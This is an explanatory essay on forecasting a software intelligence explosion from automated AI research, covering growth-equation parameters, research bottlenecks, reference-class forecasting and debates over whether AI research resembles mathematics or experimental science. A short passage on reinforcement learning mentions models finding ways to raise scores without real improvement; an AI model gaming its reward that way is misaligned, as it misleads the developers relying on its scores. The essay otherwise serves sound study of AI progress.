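# How the choice of reference class shifts forecasts of software-driven recursive self-improvement

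## The feedback loop and what limits it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Its most dramatic version is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps getting faster through better software alone, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Forecasters disagree about whether automated AI research would set one off. Some expect years of progress to fit into months, while others expect a modest speed-up that fades.

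Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts together in July 2025 to discuss the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants with strong opinions fell roughly into these two camps, and that they often talked past each other because they pictured the process of automation differently. Much of the difference lies in the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. A forecaster who likens AI research to mathematics or programming expects more thinking to yield more progress, while one who likens it to experimental science expects researchers to spend much of their time waiting for tests. To judge between these views, it helps to know what AI research consists of, what resources it consumes, and how its results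 feed back into it.

### One cycle of research

A cycle starts with an idea, perhaps a different mix of training data or a change to the training procedure. Someone writes the code and tries the idea on a small model. If the result looks good, the team repeats the test on larger models, and the ideas that still work go into the final training run for the model the company releases. Then the team evaluates that model, finds its weaknesses and starts again. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep runs from crashing and fix bugs. Breakthroughs happen occasionally, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

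Few developers publish the details of a whole cycle, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, has done so. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team ran small-scale tests of training data on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It developed the full recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion model. A small model may answer mathematics questions no better than chance, whatever data it learned from, so the team also measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer. That probability can rise well before the model starts getting answers right.

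The final run of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. About 47 days were spent building the base model, mostly by training it to predict text. The other nine were spent on post-training, the shorter stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $2.75 million. The 56 days exclude most of the work of finding the training recipe, which used far more computing than the final run.

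### Three uses of computing power

Training compute is the computing power used for the run that produces a released model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas. Inference means running a trained model, and research inference compute is used to run AI systems that do research, such as agents that write code or propose experiments. All three can use the same chips, so with a fixed stock of hardware, running more of these systems leaves less compute for their experiments.

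Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development used 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, or 82.2 percent. This development consisted of searches for good settings, failed runs, and ablations, which are tests that remove or change one ingredient at a time. It took 68.5 percent of the computing even in pretraining, where the final run is enormous, and more than 91 percent in every post-training stage. For an earlier set of models, built mainly by pretraining, the share was about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages in a modern pipeline, each of which needs its own trial and error.

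Commercial laboratories look similar. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion research computing budget in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed. Besides experiments, the remaining spending covers generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released.

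The large share of budgets spent on experiments shows that companies currently find them worth paying for. It doesn't establish that experiments are what holds AI research back, because better thinking might make it possible to get the same knowledge from fewer of them.

Research inference compute is the least documented of the three. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no public data on how much laboratories spend on it. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but its level after the increase is unknown.

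### Algorithmic efficiency and the loop

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, A has doubled. They give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, so A doubled roughly every nine months.

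A developer can use such a gain to make the same model more cheaply or to make a better model with the same chips, and either choice can help the next round of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability gains, which widen the set of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already do. In the feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable and cheaper to run, and that AI finds better algorithms.

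Feedback loops of this kind are common, and a forecaster can infer almost nothing about how fast one runs from the fact that it exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that neither half of the AI loop is automatic. A model may improve at general tasks without improving at whatever is limiting research, and more research output may not yield better systems.

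### Good's missing step

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Irving John Good, an early computer scientist, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

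Three different claims tend to run together here, and Cunningham and colleagues give each its own name:

- *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might still do the work, because of regulation or slow adoption.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems suffice to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute.
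- An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict mathematical sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

Good's premise implies that the design of better machines can be automated, and he concludes that an intelligence explosion would follow. He may not have meant anything literally infinite, but even the milder claim that progress would accelerate needs a premise he did not supply, about how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

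*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, uses a toy model to show that progress could either slow down or speed up once Good's machine exists. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though research is fully automated and the workforce doubles every time. Now suppose instead that each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, so the first takes two papers, the second three and the third four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months.

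### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to write this down. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

rate of improvement = (research effort)^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how much algorithmic efficiency rises per unit of time. In the simplest version, research effort is the number of researchers. Fuller versions combine people, AI systems and experiment compute into one quantity.

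The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress scales with the amount of research effort applied at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times the progress, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly A becomes harder to raise as it grows. If β is zero, a team of constant size keeps raising A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, that percentage falls by about a quarter each time A doubles, and if β is 0.8, by about 43 percent.

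The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the ratio of the two exponents. If A and cumulative research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that doubling the staff overnight does not double the level of technology overnight, because that level depends on all the work done so far.

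If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of A doubles the research effort those chips can supply, then research effort is proportional to A. Substituting A for research effort makes the rate of improvement proportional to A^(λ+1−β). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as A grows only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

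If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5. The growth rate rises in proportion to A^0.2, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the one before, or about 13 percent less time. If β is 0.8 instead, r drops to 0.75 and each doubling takes about 15 percent more time than the last.

These differences start small and grow. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days, which is within Forethought's ballpark range for the period just after full automation. With r at 1.5, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take about 174 days, and the number of doublings goes to infinity by day 232. With r at 0.75, the same ten doublings take about 605 days. The second path is a fizzle in the technical sense because it slows down from the first day, but it still produces a larger gain in 20 months than the 700-fold improvement that took seven years. A forecaster who expects r to be below 1 can therefore still expect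 fast progress for a while.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.5, each doubling would take 21 percent less time than the last, instead of 13 percent. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, so it is disputed whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Acceleration can also stop. Davidson and colleagues describe it as always one part of an S-curve, because returns eventually fall as a system nears some limit. Their example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, and the population had not doubled again since 2000. Even in theory, acceleration does not have to make A infinite by some date. If each doubling of A added a fixed amount to the growth rate, instead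 of multiplying it, growth would speed up forever and A would still be finite on every date.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A, which treats research as something that more copies can always supply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that a benchmark model of this kind implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. However, better algorithms also make each AI researcher more able, so effort could grow faster than A.

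AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add together. If the costs start out equal and AI cuts one almost to zero, the total falls by about half. It then stops falling until somebody improves the other process, so growth speeds up only temporarily. Their rough calibration suggests that the loop as a whole is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration but getting stronger.

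### Compute-bound, idea-bound, latency-bound

Limited compute, cognitive labour or waiting time might hold the loop back in practice. Progress is compute-bound when the main limit is experiment compute, so researchers have more promising ideas than chips to test them on. It is idea-bound when the main limit is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judging that go into research, whether people or AI systems do it. It is latency-bound when the main limit is the delay between starting a test or training run and having a result to act on.

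One small step in making Olmo 3 involved all of these. To fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model on worked examples, the team had to choose a learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. Ettinger and colleagues report that they tried four candidates in parallel for 36 hours, on 256 GPUs each, and then spent about 12 hours on evaluation and related checks. The four runs used all 1,024 GPUs in the cluster, so trying a fifth candidate at the same time would have taken more chips. A researcher who could work out the right value in advance would have needed only one run, and the team attributes its repeated post-training runs to underdeveloped theory. That one run would still have taken 36 hours on 256 GPUs. Spreading it over more chips could shorten the wait, but only up to a point.

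The waits are much longer at the scale of whole models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Forethought treats fixed experiment compute and months-long training runs as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. It argues that neither has to be permanent, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which lets the same chips run more useful tests.

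The factor that limits progress can change as automation proceeds. A laboratory that is short of good researchers today may be short of chips or time once AI can do large amounts of the thinking. How soon that happens depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Progress is idea-bound when more thinking would speed it up, which favors acceleration if the thinking can be automated. This is different from the claim in the economics of innovation that "ideas are getting harder to find", which means that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. That effect is represented by β, and it works against acceleration. A field can have both features. Pure mathematics needs almost nothing except thought, and its remaining problems may still be harder than the ones already solved. A field can also have neither,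 if every new method opens the way to several more and there is no machine time to try them. The remark that AI research is short of ideas could therefore mean that more researchers would help, or that the easy discoveries are gone.

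## What a reference class is and the two proposed for AI research

Published estimates of r disagree, and nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so forecasters compare it with fields they know better. Reference class forecasting formalizes this comparison: the forecaster gathers similar past cases, works out how often each outcome occurred, and uses those frequencies as the forecast.

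The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he came to the idea while leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a high-school textbook on decision making. After about a year, each member wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, yet the expert's own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, although Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams a fluke.

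The team had forecast from the plan and its details, which Kahneman calls the inside view. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view. They add that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a procedure for construction projects. The planner chooses a class of past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, then estimates the distribution of their outcomes and where the new project is likely to fall in it. In Flyvbjerg's data, railways cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. A railway tunnel fits both of the first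 two classes, so if its budget is $1 billion, the planner should expect a cost of $1.45 billion or $1.34 billion, depending on the class chosen.

### One case, many classes

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between classes the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they lead to opposite predictions for an English person with tuberculosis.

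In 1949 Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule doesn't help with Venn's patient if nobody has counted English people with tuberculosis in Madeira. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer cases, and with enough detail the only member left is the case itself.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, the patient has one probability of recovery given English nationality and another given tuberculosis, but no unconditional probability, so the question of which number is the true one doesn't arise. Hájek concedes that a forecaster still has to decide which one to use.

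### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ran into this problem in 2008, when they debated on a blog whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. Hanson's reference class was the few events after which growth became much faster: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives the doubling time of world output as about 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years and about 15 years today. Hanson inferred that another jump was perhaps overdue, and that the economy would then double every week to every month.

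This class contains only three past speed-ups. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) lists Hanson's doubling times, which imply speed-ups by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57. Another speed-up in that range would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. The doubling times also track different quantities, first brain size, then population, then economic output.

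*Fund UberTool?* (Hanson, 2008) also uses a less dramatic class, made up of sets of tools that help improve one another, as AI systems would if they did AI research. This mutual improvement usually runs out quickly, and Hanson counts at most three cases in history that had a large and lasting effect on world growth.

Other people chose different reference classes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. One blogger grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly had never come true. Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis". He wrote that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Someone will be able to point to a class that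 fits whatever happens, but that doesn't help forecasters choose one beforehand.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objects that putting farming and self-improving AI in one group already requires a causal theory of what matters in both. Hanson replied that his concepts came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson (2008) explains that he had never claimed that his class was the only one or that it overrode every causal argument. He thought that uncertainty weakens causal models too, because the modeller has to pick a few factors and guess their values.

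That dispute would be hard to settle by observation because each of Hanson's transitions happened once. The comparisons forecasters now use for AI research are easier to examine because they concern work that people can watch and time.

### Five features

The mathematics-and-software comparison is the view that AI research resembles fields where attempts are cheap, quick to check and limited mainly by thinking. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, compares it with the kinds of mathematics that AI is already good at. The experimental-science comparison is the view that AI research resembles fields where progress waits on costly, slow or large experiments. The name of a discipline is a poor guide to which description fits, because some software work is slow and some physical testing is fast. Five features that an observer can measure are more useful:

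- *Cost of an attempt*: the labour, money and machine time needed to try one idea once.
- *Time to a result*: the delay between starting an attempt and having a usable outcome.
- *Cost of checking*: what it takes, after the attempt, to establish that the outcome is a real improvement.
- *Transfer across scale*: how reliably the option that wins a small test also wins at full size.
- *Closeness to a ceiling*: how much improvement is possible before the work reaches a limit.

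Theorem proving fits the mathematics-and-software description best. An attempt takes only thinking, and a program such as Lean can verify each step of a proof written in its language. Patel reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar award each, in 88 hours. That is the time for one success and doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Checking can also be hard for people, because a proof that a computer can verify may be too long to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used its Claude model to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no mathematician could read, to 76,000.

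Compiler optimisation means improving how a compiler turns a program into machine instructions so that the program runs faster. Testing a change takes few resources and gives results quickly. However, engineers have worked on compilers since the 1950s, and a compiler cannot make a chip exceed its peak speed. Automating this work could therefore bring very fast progress that soon runs out.

Designing aircraft with wind tunnels involves physical experiments, but small tests work well. Once engineers have built a scale model, a measurement may take only minutes. Air flows around the model much as it would around the full-size aircraft if certain ratios match, such as the ratio of air speed to the speed of sound. Ordinary tunnels cannot match every ratio at once, so engineers correct for any mismatch.

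Drug trials fit the experimental-science description in almost every way. A late-stage trial can cost tens of millions of dollars and last years. Tests in cells and animals predict the results so poorly that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never gain approval. Better chemists could choose better candidates, but they could not shorten a five-year survival study.

In particle physics, the score depends on what counts as an attempt. A new collider costs billions of dollars and takes decades to plan and build. A weaker machine is no substitute, because its collisions may lack the energy to produce the particle physicists are looking for. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters did not find it until 2012. Once a collider has run, though, physicists can try new analyses of the recorded collisions fairly cheaply.

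### Scoring the parts of AI research

AI research contains work of both kinds. The scores below are rough, and they vary with the size of the model.

| Part of AI research | Cost of an attempt | Time to a result | Cost of checking | Transfer across scale | Closeness to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel writing | Low | Minutes to hours | Low | Good | Often close |
| Data filtering | Medium | Hours to days | Medium | Fair | Unknown |
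| Architecture search | Medium to high | Days to weeks | Medium | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Reinforcement learning | High | Days to weeks | Low for mathematics and code, high elsewhere | Often poor | Unknown |
| Evaluation | Low | Minutes to days | High | Often poor | Close for any one test |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. An engineer can check its output against that of a slower, trusted program and then time it on full-size inputs. The largest possible speedup is also easy to calculate. If a kernel already reaches 70 percent of the chip's peak speed, no rewrite of the same calculation can make it more than 1.43 times faster.

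Data filtering, the choice of which text a model learns from, falls between the two reference classes. The Olmo 3 team could test its data on small models, but only with a suitable measure. Architecture search looks for better ways to connect the parts of a neural network. It is closer to experimental science, because a design that performs better in a small model may lose its advantage in a large one.

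In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A model too weak to succeed at a task gets little to learn from, so researchers often need a large model even for a test. They also have to check whether the model got better at the task or only found a way to raise its score.

In AI evaluation, attempts are quick to make but slow to check. Running a finished model on a set of questions may take an hour, but finding out whether the answers predict how useful the model will be at work can take months.

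If AI took over all kernel writing tomorrow, researchers would still have to wait for their reinforcement learning runs, though the runs would be somewhat shorter because they use kernels too. The forecast therefore depends on how much of the research each part makes up and how much gains in one part speed up the others.

### From features to parameters

Each feature bears mainly on one parameter in models of automated research.

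| Feature | Parameter | Mathematics-and-software comparison | Experimental-science comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Returns to research (r) | Higher | Lower |
| Cost of an attempt | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Higher, so thinking can replace many experiments | Lower, probably below 1, so scarce experiment compute caps the gain |
| Time to a result | Experiment latency | Shorter | Longer, with a minimum that more thinking cannot remove |
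| Whether small tests predict large ones | Transfer across scale | Stronger, so cheap tests settle most choices | Weaker, so researchers need large runs |
| Closeness to a ceiling | Ceiling on algorithmic efficiency | Higher | Lower while the stock of chips stays fixed |

These links don't always hold. Checking lowers r only if it takes a growing share of research effort as methods improve. If it always takes half, progress is slower but r is unchanged. A high cost per attempt doesn't guarantee a low σ either. Wind-tunnel tests are expensive, and aircraft designers have replaced many of them with computer simulations. The ceiling row is the least certain. Compilers, for example, are software, but their remaining gains may be small.

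The parameters also affect one another. If small tests are misleading, only large ones are informative, so each attempt costs more and takes longer to produce a result.

### When to measure instead

A forecaster who knew the values of these parameters would not need a comparison. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses an argument from the economist Robert Lucas to support modelling causes. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted once the US Federal Reserve changed its policy and people adjusted their expectations. Lucas concluded that economists should model the deeper quantities that stay the same when policy changes.

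Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. Human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, doubled the speed of computers about every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, the next doublings would take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue against expecting a trend produced by human engineers to hold when much faster ones take over, though he doesn't believe the 36-month figure itself.

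The same argument can count against direct measurement, because researchers estimate r and σ from years in which people did most of the work, and those values may shift when AI does it. Hanson worried that new theories are easy to invent, so he thought forecasters should rely on concepts that have already worked on familiar problems. Flyvbjerg's record of transport projects supports him, because cost forecasts did not become more accurate in 70 years, despite claims of better models and data. But Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that there are open questions about the method's validity and limits even for large construction projects.

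Yudkowsky argues that the outside view should work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. The tasks in AI research don't differ that much, since theorem proving and drug trials are further from each other than AI research is from either. The workforce does, because people, not AI, did the research in all of the past cases. Comparisons should therefore be more reliable for latency and transfer, which depend mostly on the tasks, than for r, which also depends on who does them.

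Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and adjusting it for what is known about the case. If the class and the measurement give independent, unbiased estimates of the same parameter, the standard formula weights each estimate in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its standard error. A measurement with half the standard error of the class estimate therefore gets 80 percent of the weight. A laboratory can time its own experiments precisely, so its measurements of latency should already outweigh the class estimate. Measurements of r still disagree about whether it is above or below 1, so the choice of class matters much more for r, even though the comparison with the class is least reliable there.

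## The argument from mathematics and software

Early in 2026 Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind, and his essay argues for using mathematics as the reference class for AI research.

Patel's argument has four premises. AI went from weak to record-setting within about three years on mathematics that a program can check. AI research also has targets that a program can check. AI companies want methods that work and rarely need a theory of why they work. Many of the best methods came from combining existing ideas. Patel concludes that AI will soon match the best people at AI research, and that progress will then speed up sharply. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*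 (Patel, 2026), a follow-up conversation, describes a speedup in which one year brings as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which OpenAI released about six years apart. More chips drove part of that progress, so with a fixed stock of chips, better software alone would have to produce the same gain.

### From addition to open problems

In Patel's timeline, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried to solve.

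AI soon solved harder problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. In August OpenAI released ten proofs in mathematics and computer science. The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 88 hours was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

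Benchmark scores rose just as fast. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI has since revised the problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no revision could explain most of a gap that large.

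All of these achievements are proofs, counterexamples or answers to questions that somebody else had asked. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that answering such questions is only one part of mathematics. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra after that, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord expects something similar if AI takes over proof, because people would still have to choose the questions and open new fields.

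Choosing questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would run out of time before it reached the unit distance problem by going through them one by one. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without such a search. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, and points out that developers have no good test of it and therefore no good reward to train on.

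Ord thinks that proving theorems within one field runs into diminishing returns fairly quickly, because after a few decades mathematicians have proved many of the theorems that are both deep and approachable. A new field, such as probability theory in the seventeenth century, supplies more of them. In the growth equation, β would be high within a field, and opening new fields would offset it. An AI that could only prove theorems would speed up work within existing fields, where returns diminish.

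Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He adds that mathematicians care about most conjectures because work on them may lead to new theory, while an AI company would be delighted with a long list of solved, well-defined problems. Patel thus concedes Ord's point about mathematics, and the forecast then depends on whether AI research consists of such problems.

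### Where software is like mathematics

A test of a piece of code can run in seconds. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that AI systems now write much of the code in AI research and increasingly write the tests for it. Clark cites a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, a factor of more than 1,400.

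Researchers are using these abilities heavily. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the 10% of the company's researchers who use AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Higher spending doesn't prove higher output, though METR did find a real speed-up at Anthropic.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment with a clearer outcome. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with using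 no AI.

AI has also improved code that experts had already worked hard on. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of TriMul, a kernel used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. An AI method called TTT-Discover beat the best human versions by more than 15 percent. The engineers who set the task found its strategy similar to the best humans' strategy, but better executed.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows a similar pattern. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched through training settings and beat the project's human baseline. But people found one of the contest's deeper gains, a new rule called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the training time by 21 percent,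 from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. So far, the evidence that AI can carry out and tune known approaches is better than the evidence that it can find a new method like Muon.

### What it costs to check a training result

Lean can check most proofs on an ordinary computer, and a valid proof stays valid. Checks on model training are much more expensive. OpenRSI, an open research project, turns real model-development work into tasks that agents can attempt and a program can score. One run of its sample pretraining task takes 18,432 H100 GPU-hours, and one run of its post-training task takes 20,864. At the $2 per GPU-hour used to price Olmo 3, these runs cost about $37,000 and $42,000. Either would take most of a day on a cluster of 1,024 chips.

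The result is also uncertain, because two runs of the same method get different scores if they start from different random values. Suppose a new method improves the score over the old one by one standard deviation of this random variation. A researcher needs about eight runs of each method before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the improvement is half as large, it takes 32 runs of each.

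Noise also makes it easy to fool people. Someone who runs a worthless method ten times and reports only the best score will, on average, make it look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. This doesn't work in mathematics, because repeated attempts can't make a false theorem true.

Responding to Patel's essay on X, Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into scores that a system can raise without gaming them. Patel replied that AI research already has such scores. One is the loss on held-out text, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and how fast it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He also argued that real advances show up on many measures at once. Researchers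 invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

Held-out loss is a strong measure for pretraining and hard to game as long as the test text stays secret. It is less useful for post-training, which deliberately changes how a model responds. Patel's other measures are harder to game but slow. The relativity test, for instance, would require training a model from scratch on old texts for every method a researcher wanted to compare.

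Patel's research makes it even harder to choose a score. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because of better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. This helps Patel's case, because AI could take over that work. However, loss on a fixed sample of text favours training data that resembles the sample, so somebody still has to judge which text is worth predicting.

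### Recipes, theory and the transformer

Patel has good grounds for claiming that AI companies need working recipes more than theory. The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates and picked the one that worked best. An elegant explanation would not have helped the team unless it led to a better model.

But this premise also supports the other side, since the less AI research relies on theory, the more it relies on experiments. A mathematician can reach an answer by thinking, because the rules determine what follows from what, but a researcher without a theory that predicts which recipe will work has to run the recipe and see, as in the experimental sciences.

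In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large groups of GPUs within a few years, and that this will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature. He thinks that as software becomes easier to write, good ideas could become much more valuable than good execution.

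Patel thinks AI can find the good ideas too, because it has read everything and can persistently connect neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017. He draws on an unfinished blog post by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Attention, which lets a model draw directly on any part of a text, was already familiar by then. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added it to a translation model in 2014. That model still processed words one at a time. The transformer's main step was to keep attention but remove this restriction, so that chips could process a whole sentence in parallel.

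Two years may be a slight overestimate. The transformer also used residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside it in a stable range. Researchers published residual connections in December 2015 and layer normalisation in July 2016. An inventor in mid-2015 would have needed substitutes for both and would have had slower chips, since the transformer's developers trained it on a type of GPU that Nvidia released in 2016. All the main parts were still available about a year before anyone combined them, which supports the general point.

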